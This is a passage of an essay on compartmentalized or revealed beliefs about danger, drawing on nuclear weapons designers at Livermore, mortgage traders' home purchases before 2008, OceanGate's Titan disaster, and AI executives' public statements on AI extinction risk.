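Physicists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which opened east of San Francisco in 1952, designed nuclear weapons in peacetime and for whole careers, whereas the Manhattan Project's scientists had built them for a few years during a war. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson moved to the town of Livermore to study the designers and found people who had learned to be at ease with the bomb. Many critics had assumed that nobody could do this work without somehow hiding its purpose from themselves, and the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton developed that assumption into a theory.

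### Numbing and doubling

Lifton used two ideas to explain how decent people could work on weapons of mass killing. One was *psychic numbing*, in which a person stops feeling what the facts would normally make him feel. In the Columbia University interview *Dr. Robert Jay Lifton*, he said that psychiatrists and even theologians had once worked to reduce Americans' fear of nuclear weapons, but that people would have gone numb without their help. He thought this was dangerous because some nuclear fear was appropriate.

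Lifton's other idea, *doubling*, came from his study of doctors who took part in Nazi killings. In doubling, a person forms a second self that works almost independently of the first. *The Nazi Doctors* (Lifton, 1986) also applies the idea to an imagined physicist who is devoted to his family and opposed to violence. The physicist develops a "nuclear-weapons self" that builds bombs, argues for them and may recommend using them in a limited war. His decency helps him do this, because he is sure of his own humanity and credits his second self with it too.

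Lifton (1987), in *Images of Nuclear War and Human Destruction*, wrote that the second self protects people from guilt and the fear of death. They keep their conscience but transfer it to the weapons work, so that building the bomb becomes a duty. A weapons physicist might then feel guilty about a badly made warhead but not about a well-made one. Colleagues who share his unexamined assumptions make this easier. So does what Lifton called *nuclearism*, a dependence on the weapons for strength and protection regardless of the evidence.

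Lifton wrote in 1987 that he was describing a mechanism that can occur in many kinds of people, not equating nuclear strategists with Nazi doctors. He and Markusen developed the comparison in *The Genocidal Mentality* (1990), drawing on interviews with physicists and retired admirals. According to Kirkus Reviews, they qualified the comparison but still concluded that weapons designers had much in common with the doctors.

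Doubling is a strong form of compartmentalization. The physicist knows what a warhead does to a city, but his second self keeps that knowledge from troubling him. If Lifton is right, the horror is still there but suppressed.

### Gusterson's fieldwork

Gusterson had campaigned for a freeze on nuclear weapons and had bad dreams about nuclear war. The campaign once sent him to a high school to debate Tom Ramos, a Livermore weapons designer. In *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists* (Dreifus, 2002), he said he was shocked to find that he liked Ramos. He moved to Livermore as a graduate student in 1987. His book *Nuclear Rites* (1996) followed two and a half years of research there, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997).

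Gusterson had no security clearance, so he never watched anyone design a weapon, and the laboratory let him into only its cafeteria. In *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?*, he described how he got to know the scientists outside work. A fellow student's father, who designed weapons, spent three hours telling Gusterson his life story and then gave him the names of five colleagues. They referred him to others, and soon dozens of scientists were willing to talk. He also lived with laboratory employees in three successive houses, went to church on Sundays, ran up a bar tab, and joined the laboratory's baseball and basketball leagues.

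The anthropologist had expected right-wing Republicans, but he met more liberals than conservatives among the scientists. Some had protested against the Vietnam War or worked for civil rights. About 70 percent were active Christians, mostly in mainstream churches. Some of these Christians suffered when churches attacked the laboratory in the 1980s, according to MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*.

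Few designers said they had joined to design nuclear weapons. They talked about the computers and lasers, the teamwork and not having to wear a tie. A professor who had taught several of them told Gusterson that his gentler students went to the weapons laboratories, while the cut-throat ones became professors. The student's father was an exception, having escaped from North Korea and wanting to help fight communism.

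McMaster University's *Writing Problems* retells Gusterson's account of "Sylvia", a Japanese-American weapons designer whose aunt had witnessed the bombing of Hiroshima and suffered radiation sickness. Sylvia said she had chosen the laboratory partly because she was afraid of big weapons and wanted to see for herself what was going on. She felt that her work protected children.

Gusterson asked everyone he interviewed whether they thought about the ethics of their work. Over and over, they told him he was lucky to have found them, because they thought about it and their colleagues didn't. He concluded that many people were thinking about ethics alone, in a laboratory that gave them no place to think about it together. When he asked whether anyone would ever use the weapons, and whether they had nightmares about nuclear war, they answered "No, of course not" to both questions.

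### How newcomers learned to be at ease

The designers justified their work by deterrence, the theory that a country won't attack a rival that can destroy it in return. One man who had protested against the Vietnam War in graduate school found few physics jobs when he finished. He reasoned that any conventional weapons he designed would kill people, whereas nuclear weapons would save lives by preventing war. Another told Gusterson that working on conventional weapons would be immoral. A designer who accepts this argument doesn't need a second self to build a more reliable warhead, because he believes that building it is good.

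In Gusterson's account, people learned this outlook as they learned the job. Norris Bradbury, who succeeded Oppenheimer at Los Alamos, used to tell new employees that they were there only "to buy time for the politicians", according to Los Alamos Study Group's *Bulletin #165* (2013). A newcomer who accepted this could leave the question of war to the politicians and concentrate on the physics.

As at Los Alamos, secrecy left fewer people to question the lesson. *Nuclear Rites* (Yee, 1998), a review of Gusterson's book, notes that Gusterson treated getting a clearance as a rite of passage. It admitted a scientist to a select group, and afterwards the scientist watched his own behaviour and avoided peace activists' meetings. One wife learned what her husband's project was only when she sat in on his interview with Gusterson.

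The designers' vocabulary also made it easier not to picture the victims. Gusterson told the antinuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott that designers always called a bomb a "device" and described people as "carbonized", never "incinerated". He found that when they did mention the human body, they tended to treat it as a set of components that interact with blast waves and flying glass.

Designers cared most about the nuclear tests, and an apprentice became a full designer by getting a test of his own. A leading designer spent about 18 months preparing for a test, working up to 80 hours a week towards the end, and some slept on cots in their offices. By the late 1980s a test could cost $50 million, and the laboratories ran about 18 a year. The crew lowered the device into a deep hole in the Nevada desert, filled the hole and watched needles flicker in a control room. Within hours the ground usually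 collapsed into a crater. Afterwards people felt let down, as they might after finishing a dissertation.

Gusterson thought designers also learned an emotional lesson from the tests. When a designer predicted what his bomb would do and then saw it happen, he felt that people controlled the weapons. According to MIT Technology Review's account of Gusterson's argument, this confidence spread from the physics to the politics, so that a successful test seemed to show that deterrence worked too. That doesn't follow, because a test of how well a physicist understands plutonium can't show what a frightened president will do.

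"Never" is also a stronger claim than the designers may have noticed. If the chance of nuclear war were only 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one during a 40-year career would be about 33 percent. Gusterson complained to Caldicott that people at the laboratories had a "stunted imagination" about politics and assumed the present international order would last.

Humour at Livermore could be at Gusterson's expense. When Gusterson gave a talk about his research, a hydrogen bomb designer came in a loincloth and shook a goat's head with a rattle in it each time Gusterson made a point. Gusterson took this as a satire on himself as the anthropologist among the savages. The designer evidently knew how his profession looked to outsiders and could joke about it.

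### Learning the language of nuclear war

The researcher Carol Cohn recorded in herself the change in feelings that Gusterson could observe in designers only from the outside. In the summer of 1984 she attended a two-week workshop on nuclear strategy, then spent a year at a university centre among what she called defence intellectuals, civilians who developed theories of how to deter or fight a nuclear war. They didn't design warheads, but like the designers they talked calmly about mass death all day. *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987) describes most of them as charming, funny and decent.

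The men spoke of "clean bombs", which release more of their energy as blast and less as radiation, and of "countervalue attacks", which destroy cities. Cohn planned to keep translating such phrases in her head. She tried asking questions in ordinary English, but the men treated her as ignorant or simple-minded, so she switched to their terms. She then found that she couldn't express some of her thoughts. Anyone who used the word "peace" sounded like a soft-headed activist, and the nearest expert term was "strategic stability", which refers to the balance of weapons.

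A calculation Cohn quotes shows how a strategist could reason about nuclear war without thinking about the people in either country. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, with one warhead per missile, and it takes two warheads to destroy a missile in its silo. A country that fires everything destroys 500 enemy missiles and has none left, while its victim still has 500. A magazine article concluded that "the aggressor ends up worse off than the aggressed". The victim could use its remaining missiles to destroy the aggressor's cities, but the conclusion astonished Cohn because a thousand nuclear explosions would already have devastated the victim's country while the aggressor's was untouched.

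The more Cohn talked this way, the less frightened she was of nuclear war. She says this was because her attention went into mastering the acronyms, which made her feel in control of the weapons, and because the language described war only from the position of someone launching missiles. She found that she could talk about nuclear weapons for days without once thinking of the people they would burn. Sometimes she reached an insight with great effort, then realised that she had known it before she arrived and had forgotten it, "at least functionally, if not absolutely".

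Cohn compartmentalized without wanting to. She knew what a nuclear attack does to people, but that knowledge didn't come to mind while she was comparing missile plans, much as the engineer in the earlier example didn't think of AI while planning her pension. IGCC (2025), a University of California research institute, summarizes her as arguing that the language let strategists put off facing the consequences of nuclear weapons. Cohn herself is less accusing, writing that learning the language is not a "conscious, cold-blooded decision" to ignore the victims.

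### Suppressed horror or none

Numbing is hard to distinguish from what Gusterson and Cohn describe, if it means only that feeling fades. The larger disagreement is about doubling. Lifton thought that a second self protects designers from guilt and dread, while Gusterson's account allows that many of them had little left to protect themselves from. Their calm looks the same on an ordinary working day, but it should look different in other circumstances:

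| Circumstance | If a designer suppresses horror | If training removed it |
|---|---|---|
| First years in the job | Distress, then growing effort to avoid the subject | Distress fades with practice |
| Hearing a survivor describe Hiroshima | He avoids it or reacts strongly | He listens, perhaps with pity, and goes back to work |
| Compared with laboratory staff who don't work on weapons | He is more guarded, because he has more guilt to avoid | He is about as calm as they are |
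| After leaving | Horror may return once he no longer needs to keep it away | He stays calm, or fear returns slowly |

These are inferences from the two theories, and nobody seems to have tested them systematically at Livermore. The best evidence that training alone can reduce fear comes from Gusterson and Cohn. Both arrived as opponents of nuclear weapons and had reason to hold on to their fear. Neither was building a bomb, so neither had guilt about building one to escape. Yet Cohn lost much of her fear in the mid-1980s, and in 2002 Gusterson told Dreifus that he had absorbed the scientists' ease and no longer had the dreams. The end of the Cold War could also explain why his dreams stopped, but it can't explain Cohn's earlier change.

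Gusterson's interviews with three men who had watched bombs explode above ground come closest to testing the effect of a vivid reminder of what the weapons do. One man called the blast "a very spectacular result". Another had a heavy feeling that left him with lasting misgivings. The third crouched in terror and wet himself. He could discuss warheads as technically as anyone, but he eventually stopped working on them. Lifton might say that the blast brought out horror the man had suppressed, but a huge explosion would terrify most people, and his fear may have been new. Testing moved underground in the 1960s, so younger designers had no such experience.

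Lifton's reading has some support too. Cohn cites interviews by Steven Kull, who found that some nuclear strategists were aware, at least at times, that their models didn't match the real world. They said they kept using the models because "other people" believed in them, but couldn't say who. If they half knew the models were wrong and still used them to plan wars, their beliefs were nearly divided. But that division would be about the models' accuracy, and it doesn't show that the strategists were suppressing horror.

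Gusterson saw possible denial in the designers' habit of describing bombs as babies and tests as births, and told Caldicott that they might be insisting their work was about life. When he asked the designers, they said people describe any creative work that way, which is true. Cohn, who heard a lot of sexual imagery from strategists, warns against simply reading people's motives from their metaphors.

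Gaps in what well-informed people knew are a better sign of avoidance. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States had promised to negotiate in good faith to end the arms race. Gusterson found that most people at the laboratories didn't know this. One designer flatly told him he was wrong, which made Gusterson so angry that he mailed the designer a photocopy of the treaty. The designer's ignorance could be due to selective attention, but it could also be due to the press having said little about the clause.

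On the whole, the evidence favours training as the explanation for most designers. It accounts for the calm of visitors as well as staff without assuming a hidden self. Lifton's theory is also hard to refute. He described doubling as an "equilibrium" that lets a person function, so someone who shows no distress fits the theory. It makes sense to assume a second self, like Davidson's divided mind, only in someone who shows signs of strain.

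That conclusion doesn't settle whether the designers were right to be calm. Lifton was convinced that the weapons threatened human survival, so he saw the designers' confidence as a falsehood they had absorbed. If deterrence works, they had much less to deny. MIT Technology Review's critic complained that Gusterson refused to judge between the designers and their opponents. His restraint was still useful for describing how people come to feel at ease.

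The designers slept well, which was consistent with their claim that nobody would ever use the weapons. An AI executive who announces a 25 percent chance of disaster and sleeps equally well has a calm that doesn't match his estimate. Cohn, however, lost her fear even though she never stopped thinking of nuclear strategy as a destructive enterprise. If working with a danger every day wears away fear in people who still believe in the danger, an executive's calm is weak evidence that he privately thinks the risk is low.

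### What interviews could miss

Gusterson had only the designers' word that they had no nightmares. A designer who was suppressing his horror might say the same and believe it. Others might have hidden their nightmares because their careers depended on security clearances and a foreign anthropologist was writing down their answers.

Gusterson found people through the suggestions of other scientists, and people tend to recommend colleagues who are articulate and at peace with their work. Anyone who had quit in distress was probably harder to reach. He also didn't know how the scientists had felt about nuclear weapons before they were hired. Some may already have been calm about them, in which case their calm was a result of the laboratory's hiring rather than its training.

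Selection continued after people joined the laboratory. Hugh DeWitt, a theoretical physicist at Livermore since 1957 who never designed a weapon, became a public critic of the laboratory in the 1970s. In *At Peace With The Bomb*, a 1989 article, he agreed with Gusterson that his Livermore colleagues lost no sleep over their work. He wrote that nuclear war seemed remote to them, even to those who ran computer war games for a living. But he added that people who didn't share the top managers' hawkish view of the Soviet Union never reached high positions. A visitor who met mostly contented senior staff couldn't tell how many others had kept quiet or left.

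Gusterson did give his subjects a chance to respond. According to Yee, the book ends with fourteen pages of comments by nine of them, including laboratory workers, local church leaders and antinuclear activists. Such comments can correct a misquotation or an unfair portrait, but they are less useful for detecting suppressed horror, because people who suppress it are unlikely to report it.

Researchers could run a stronger study by interviewing physicists before their first day at the laboratory and again after one, five and ten years, even if they had left by then. For comparison, they would also follow new staff doing unclassified research at the same site. The results would favour Lifton if only the weapons designers became evasive about victims, and Gusterson if both groups grew calm at the same rate.

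### When the reasons changed

The end of the Cold War was something like the removal test that Germany's surrender had been at Los Alamos. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, yet Gusterson reports that the laboratories still employed roughly as many weapons scientists as before, on larger budgets. Anyone who had joined to fight communism had lost that reason. But most of the designers he knew had given a broader one, that nuclear weapons stop countries from attacking each other, and it still applied because Russia had thousands of them. Almost no event could remove a reason that broad, so the removal test can't show whether it kept people at work.

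In the late 1980s Livermore insisted that it couldn't be sure old weapons still worked unless it kept exploding some. Ray Kidder, a veteran designer, publicly disagreed. The United States stopped testing in 1992, and in May 1993 the energy secretary called in the laboratory directors to argue for more tests. Gusterson recounts in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* that the meeting went badly for them. On the second afternoon, one director offered to keep the weapons reliable without testing if the laboratories received as much money as before. The laboratories got $4.5 billion a year at first, and later more than $8 billion.

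The laboratory had called tests essential, but within a decade it was saying they weren't, and its staff had come to agree. New lasers and supercomputers gave them legitimate reasons to change their minds, although some older designers still said that nothing could replace a live test. But the director made his offer before the laboratories had built most of those machines. Either he and his colleagues had exaggerated the need for tests, or the prospect of funding made it easier for them to believe in an alternative.

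## Mortgage traders' homes and the Titan submersible

The Livermore directors' claims about nuclear testing are hard to interpret because their budgets depended on what they said. One way around this problem is to look at choices people make outside their jobs, with their own money or safety at stake. If a chef recommends the oysters to every customer but never eats them himself, he may think they're unsafe. A belief inferred from such a choice is a *revealed belief*. The inference can be wrong, since the chef may dislike oysters. It also works only if he can avoid the danger by acting differently and nobody is paying him to eat them.

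### Whether Wall Street knew

Before the 2008 financial crisis, American lenders sold many of their mortgages to banks, which bundled them into securities for investors. House prices in 20 large metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30 percent by 2011. Many people later believed that the bankers had seen the crash coming and carried on because investors would bear the losses. Lawsuits uncovered emails in which bankers called their own products garbage, and an official inquiry concluded that "alarm bells were clanging" inside the banks. But in August 2007 Joseph Cassano of the insurer AIG told investors he could hardly imagine losing a dollar on its mortgage contracts. He had every reason to reassure them, so we can't tell from this whether he believed it.

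*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) examined how mortgage traders bought and sold their own homes. A home is a large part of most families' wealth, and banks don't pay their staff bonuses for buying one. A trader who expected prices to collapse across the country would at least have put off buying a second home. The economists considered homes better evidence of traders' beliefs than shares in their own company, because employees may hold those out of loyalty.

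Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2013), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, took their sample from the attendance list of the mortgage-securities industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas at the start of 2006 with about 1,760 people registered. They wanted middle managers, mostly vice presidents and managing directors, because these people priced the securities and were closer to the loans than chief executives were. They drew 613 names at random, with extra people from firms at the centre of the crisis such as Lehman Brothers and Countrywide. After removing people who worked on credit cards or student loans, lived abroad or couldn't be identified in public records, they had 400. They used property and tax records to find which homes each person had owned between 2000 and 2010. According to the online appendix, they also searched for homes owned by a spouse or a family trust, so a manager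 couldn't have hidden a purchase that way.

A manager who bought a beach house in 2005 may only have been doing what other well-paid people did, so the economists needed comparison groups. One was made up of 400 analysts who studied large companies other than homebuilders. They worked for similar firms and also earned more during the boom, but had no special knowledge of mortgages. The other had 400 lawyers who didn't specialise in real estate, matched to the managers by age and location.

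### What the managers bought

A homeowner who recognised a housing bubble might still not sell before the crash, because moving is expensive and it's hard to know when a bubble will burst. Cheng and colleagues therefore also looked for simple caution, meaning that a homeowner didn't buy another home or move to a more expensive one. They excluded first homes because people often buy those when they reach a certain stage of life, whatever they think of the market.

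| Transactions per 100 homeowners | Mortgage managers | Analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Bought another home or a more expensive one, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Bought another home or a more expensive one, 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
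| Bought another home or a more expensive one, 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

The mortgage managers sold fewer homes than the analysts in all three years, and they bought more than either the analysts or the lawyers. After adjusting for age and for whether people already owned several homes, the economists found that the managers made about seven more purchases per 100 homeowners than the analysts in 2005, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. The managers' lead over the lawyers was smaller and could be due to chance.

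Managers in Southern California were less careful than those in New York, although their region had the bigger bubble and managers who understood what was happening should have been most careful there. In 2004 and 2005, managers in Southern California made about 22 more purchases a year per 100 homeowners than analysts there did, while the difference in New York was between five and six. The Southern California figure is rough because it is based on only 52 people.

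Cheng and colleagues also calculated whether each person's trades had paid off by the end of 2010, compared with keeping the homes they owned at the start of 2000. Trading cost the managers 3.8 percentage points of return, and the analysts and lawyers about 2 points each. Again, only the gap between managers and analysts was statistically significant. Managers whose firms issued mortgage securities lost 7.2 points, and those whose firms invested in them lost 1.6. Managers at the firms whose shares fell furthest in the crisis also did worse than those at the firms that came through it best.

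### What the purchases rule out

Suppose a trader knew in 2005 that house prices would soon collapse nationwide, but kept selling mortgage securities because he would collect his bonus first. Greed would explain why he kept selling, but it would also have given him a strong reason to protect his own savings. If most of the managers had been like him, they would have bought fewer homes than the analysts did. The managers bought more, which is good evidence that the typical manager didn't foresee the crash.

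A minority of the managers could still have foreseen the housing crash. If 40 of the 400 had done so and bought no homes, the managers' purchases in a busy year might have fallen from 12 per 100 homeowners to about 11, a difference too small for the study to detect.

The purchases also don't show what the managers thought of the loans they handled. Many of those loans were subprime, meaning they went to borrowers with poor credit, and the managers weren't subprime borrowers themselves. A trader could have misled investors about loans he thought were bad while sincerely, but wrongly, believing that house prices in general would hold up. In a summary for the website VoxEU, Cheng, Raina and Xiong wrote that their results don't contradict the evidence that bad incentives led to careless lending. They argued that if Wall Street was complicit in that lending, it didn't expect a wider crash.

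Compartmentalization is harder to exclude than cynicism. The method assumes that people use what they know when they make an important private decision. That is reasonable for a trader who knowingly exploits his customers, since he is unlikely to forget the scheme when spending his own money. But another trader might have studied falling prices at work and never thought of them while looking at beach houses, much as the engineer left AI out of her pension plan. His purchases would look just like those of a trader who didn't know prices were falling. The economists also had no record of what the 400 managers said about house prices, so they couldn't compare the managers' professed beliefs with their conduct, which they would have needed to do to find a divided belief.

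### Other reasons to buy a house

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't see the rest of the managers' finances. A manager might have bought a house and also bet against housing, for example by short-selling homebuilders' shares to profit if they fell. The economists doubt that many did. Such bets are costly and can fail if prices rise for another year before falling, and homebuilders' shares don't closely track the value of a particular house.

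Bonuses are a more ordinary explanation for the purchases. Mortgage managers who bought homes in 2000–2003 reported an average income of about $246,000, and those who bought in 2004–2006 reported $339,000. People who feel rich may buy a bigger house even if they expect its price to fall. But a manager who foresaw the crash should also have realised that his bonuses wouldn't last, and spent less of his income on housing. Instead, the average price of the managers' homes rose from 3.2 to 3.4 times their income, and the ratio for the analysts rose by about as much. This check is weak because the incomes come from mortgage applications and probably leave out some pay.

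In 2007 and 2008, the managers were much more likely than the analysts or lawyers to sell homes they had bought during the boom, and managers who had lost their jobs accounted for much of the difference. A family might also accept a loss on a beach house because they expect to enjoy it for twenty years, but then we would expect them to keep it. Cheng and colleagues infer that the managers had been too optimistic about their future incomes.

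Finally, a shrewd buyer could have planned to stop paying if prices fell, leaving the lender with the loss. Such a buyer would have borrowed as much as possible and favoured states where lenders can't pursue a borrower's other assets. The managers did neither, and their typical mortgage stayed near 80 percent of the price throughout, about the same as the other groups'.

Some managers probably had one of these reasons, but together they don't explain the pattern well. Most managers seem to have believed that housing was safe, and Cheng and colleagues say their tests can't show why. Perhaps nobody could have identified the bubble from the information available, or perhaps colleagues reinforced one another's denial, as in Roland Bénabou's model. Bénabou's model would fit the poor results of people at the firms most deeply involved. Hiring could also explain those results because, as the economists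 point out, a firm may prefer optimists, who need less pay to sell a product they believe in.

### The warnings Stockton Rush received

Stockton Rush, the chief executive and chief pilot of OceanGate, risked his life as well as his money. OceanGate, based in Washington State, took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic*, about 3,800 metres down. Its submersible, Titan, had a carbon-fibre hull glued to titanium ends, and no independent body had certified it. Rush had received warnings about the submersible for five years, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025).

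In January 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, gave Rush a list of 26 components that needed repair or further attention, and argued for more tests of the hull. In a two-hour meeting that Rush recorded, Rush said the company had hired Lochridge for his careful approach to safety, but that this was now "fundamentally opposite of the approach that I want to take". OceanGate fired Lochridge four days later. When he complained to the federal workplace safety agency, the company sued him, and he withdrew the complaint that December, before the agency had started its investigation.

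In March 2018 more than 20 people in the submersible industry signed a letter warning that OceanGate's "experimental" approach could end in catastrophe. The Marine Technology Society, a professional body, wouldn't send it officially, but Rush received a draft. He called the chairman of the society's submersibles committee to complain.

An experienced submersible operator joined a test dive in the Bahamas in April 2019 and heard loud cracking from the hull. He told Rush which part it came from, and warned him by email that a crack could spread and destroy the vessel. Rush kept diving. OceanGate's engineering director found the hull data alarming and refused to approve that summer's *Titanic* trips. In May, staff found a large crack. Rush fired the engineering director, and the company used the hull for at least one more crewed dive before tests at an outside facility led it to retire the hull.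 OceanGate told customers that it had cancelled the season because of a problem with the support ship, and didn't mention the crack.

### The bang on Dive 80

Rush relied on a monitoring system for the replacement hull. Acoustic sensors detected the sound of breaking fibres, strain gauges measured how the hull deformed, and a screen showed the pilot a green, yellow or red signal. Rush set the thresholds himself, and none of his employees could explain how he chose them. Small models and the first hull had made loud noises before they failed, so he expected the new hull to give him enough warning to surface. A University of Washington engineer told the investigators that the system could help someone judge, between dives, whether the hull was still fit to use, but wasn't designed to predict a sudden failure during a dive.

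On 15 July 2022, as Titan neared the surface at the end of Dive 80, the people inside and others in a small boat heard a loud bang. Until then, strain on the hull had changed linearly with depth. From the next dive on, it no longer did in shallow water. The Coast Guard concluded that layers of carbon fibre in the hull had separated.

OceanGate's engineering director at the time noticed that some readings had shifted and told Rush. Rush decided that Titan had probably moved in its frame and that nobody needed to investigate further. The company had plotted strain against time, which hid the change. When investigators plotted the same numbers against depth, they saw it immediately. In *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), the National Transportation Safety Board also found the company's analysis of its hull data flawed.

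Rush didn't need an engineer to recognize one of the warning signs. He had often said that the sound to worry about was new noise from a hull that had gone quiet. The company's dive log recorded that Titan's hull went quiet during the 2021 dives and became much noisier in 2022, so by his own standard he should have stopped diving.

OceanGate then left Titan outdoors for most of a Newfoundland winter, without the cover that a storage company had offered to supply for $1,750. OceanGate was running out of money and asked its employees to go unpaid for a while. Rush lent it $1.85 million between June 2022 and May 2023. The engineering director left in early 2023 because he thought safety "was being compromised way too much", and Rush didn't replace him. On 18 June 2023 Rush took four people down towards the *Titanic*, and at 3,346 metres the hull collapsed, killing all five.

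### What Rush's last dive shows

Rush was Titan's main pilot, so he almost certainly expected to come back. If he had sold tickets but made excuses never to board, we would suspect that he privately thought the submersible was extremely dangerous.

Rush's willingness to dive in Titan puts only a rough upper limit on how dangerous he thought it was. Test pilots and mountaineers knowingly accept risks that most people would refuse. If Rush thought he had a 1 percent chance of dying and that the *Titanic* was worth the risk, he would still have boarded. But he presented Titan to customers as practically indestructible, so if he did believe the risk was that high, he would have been deceiving the people who shared it with him.

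He also misled them about the evidence, as people can do even when they sincerely believe their conclusion. OceanGate's count of Titan's dives included 49 made with the scrapped hull. The replacement hull made only 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 metres, before it began taking passengers to the *Titanic*.

Rush's belief that Titan was sound could have been an honest mistake by someone who understood too little about carbon fibre. He didn't have the expertise to interpret the strain data, the models did make noise before they failed, and the hull had already survived several trips to the wreck. A submersible that shifts in its frame might well make a bang.

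But an honest, incompetent person should sometimes cancel a safe dive by mistake. Rush's known mistakes nearly all favoured diving. OceanGate's scoring system was supposed to cancel a dive after three serious safety problems, but the Coast Guard found no case where it had. The two senior employees who resisted Rush in 2018 and 2019 lost their jobs. He ignored his own warning sign when acting on it would have interrupted the season. The Coast Guard blamed his decision to keep diving on financial pressure and overconfidence, among other things. It also suggested that someone in the engineering post, which he left empty, might have stopped the 2023 expedition, although OceanGate was asking staff to forgo their pay and may have been unable to fill the post.

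Motivated reasoning therefore seems the better explanation. It also fits how Rush gave up the first hull. He retired it only after outside tests had confirmed the damage and he could no longer make a plausible case for using it. Ziva Kunda found that this is when people give up a conclusion they want. But all of this evidence comes from how he treated warnings over five years, not from his decision to board Titan on the last morning, which he would have made whether his confidence came from ignorance or wishful thinking. Whether people take a risk themselves can reveal that they are lying about it, but not whether a sincere mistake is honest or motivated.

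Having a lot at stake may make the bias worse. Each loan Rush made to OceanGate gave him another reason to want Titan to be sound, just as a trader who owns two houses has more reason than a tenant to dismiss talk of a crash. Making decision-makers share the losses should discourage people who know they are selling something dangerous, but it does less to restrain people who have convinced themselves it is safe. For this reason, Cheng and colleagues doubted that changing bankers' pay would be enough to prevent another crisis.

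### Dangers that fall on everyone

Rush's decision to board the Titan is evidence that he thought it was safe, because he could have stayed on the ship. An AI executive's decision to keep working is weaker evidence that he doesn't expect a catastrophe. He and his family would die in one along with everyone else, but resigning would do little to protect them because they would still live in a world with advanced AI.

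The important factor is how much a person could reduce his own risk by staying out. The figures here are invented and are based on the assumption that one executive's resignation would hardly change the outcome.

| Person | Own risk if he takes part | Own risk if he stays out | Risk he avoids by staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot who thinks the dive is safe | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1 points |
| Pilot who thinks the dive is dangerous | 10% | 0% | 10 points |
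| AI executive who thinks AI is fairly safe | 1% | About 1% | Almost nothing |
| AI executive who thinks AI is very dangerous | 25% | About 25% | Almost nothing |

The two pilots have very different reasons to stay ashore, so we learn something about what one of them believes when he boards. The two executives both have almost no selfish reason to resign, and they would lose the same salary and shares, so if both stay, we can't tell which of them believes the higher figure. A cynical trader who foresaw the housing crash could have kept his job and sold his house, but an AI executive has no equivalent way to keep his job and escape the danger.

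James Conant was in the same position at the Trinity test. His presence suggests that he didn't expect the blast to kill him where he was. It isn't evidence either way about whether he thought the atmosphere might ignite, because that would have killed him at Harvard too.

A founder may have more influence than the table assumes. If she thinks closing her company would lower everyone's risk, including her own, from 25 to 24 percent, she has some selfish reason to stop, but many people would accept one extra point of risk for a fortune and a place in history. If she thinks closing would raise the risk to 27 percent, fear for her own life is a reason to continue. In both cases her decision depends on how she thinks her company changes the risk, so we learn little from it about how large she thinks the total risk is.

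The method still works for narrower dangers. If a company sells self-driving cars, we can learn something from whether its chief executive lets one take her children to school. The method can also work when the value of a private choice depends on whether a catastrophe happens, as with the thirty-year loan the engineer might take out. Building a remote shelter would be evidence of fear, but not building one wouldn't show much, since a person who expects AI to kill everyone has no reason to think a shelter would help. An employee who gives up shares to leave an AI company is no safer afterwards, so her sacrifice is better evidence of what she thinks is right than of how likely she thinks she is to die.

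## AI executives: warnings, conduct and private letters

An AI executive can't show that he fears a catastrophe by staying away from it, as a submersible pilot who fears a dive can. Evidence about his beliefs has to come from what he has told different audiences, what he wrote privately, and what he did afterward. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei have each left a long record. Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and later started a rival, xAI. Amodei worked at OpenAI before he helped found Anthropic. Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI has made many of the founders' private emails public.

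*Making Sense of the Death Race*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the fullest argument that such people have divided beliefs. It is part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares are veteran AI risk researchers who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone if anybody builds it soon.

### What the executives have said

Altman warned about AI before he had an AI company to promote. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June, while he was helping to set up OpenAI, he said publicly that AI would "probably, most likely lead to the end of the world", but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, a late 2024 article, quotes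 both remarks and traces how his tone changed. In November 2023 he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." In a September 2024 essay about the future, the only specific drawback he named was disruption to jobs.

His warnings also varied with the audience. In 2023 interviews he repeatedly described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", Häggström notes. When he addressed Congress that year, he listed concerns about privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and the economy but didn't mention extinction, according to *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, another page of the If Anyone Builds It supplement. He wasn't hiding his view from legislators, though, since he, Amodei and hundreds of others signed a public statement that year ranking extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

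Musk once called AI "far more dangerous than nukes". In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a moratorium on more powerful systems, and he founded xAI the same year. In remarks that Yudkowsky and Soares date to June 2025, he said he had been dragging his feet on AI and humanoid robots because he didn't want to "make Terminator real". Then he realised it was happening with or without him, and that he could "either be a spectator or a participant". He thought AI would most likely be good for humanity, but he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, because he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen".

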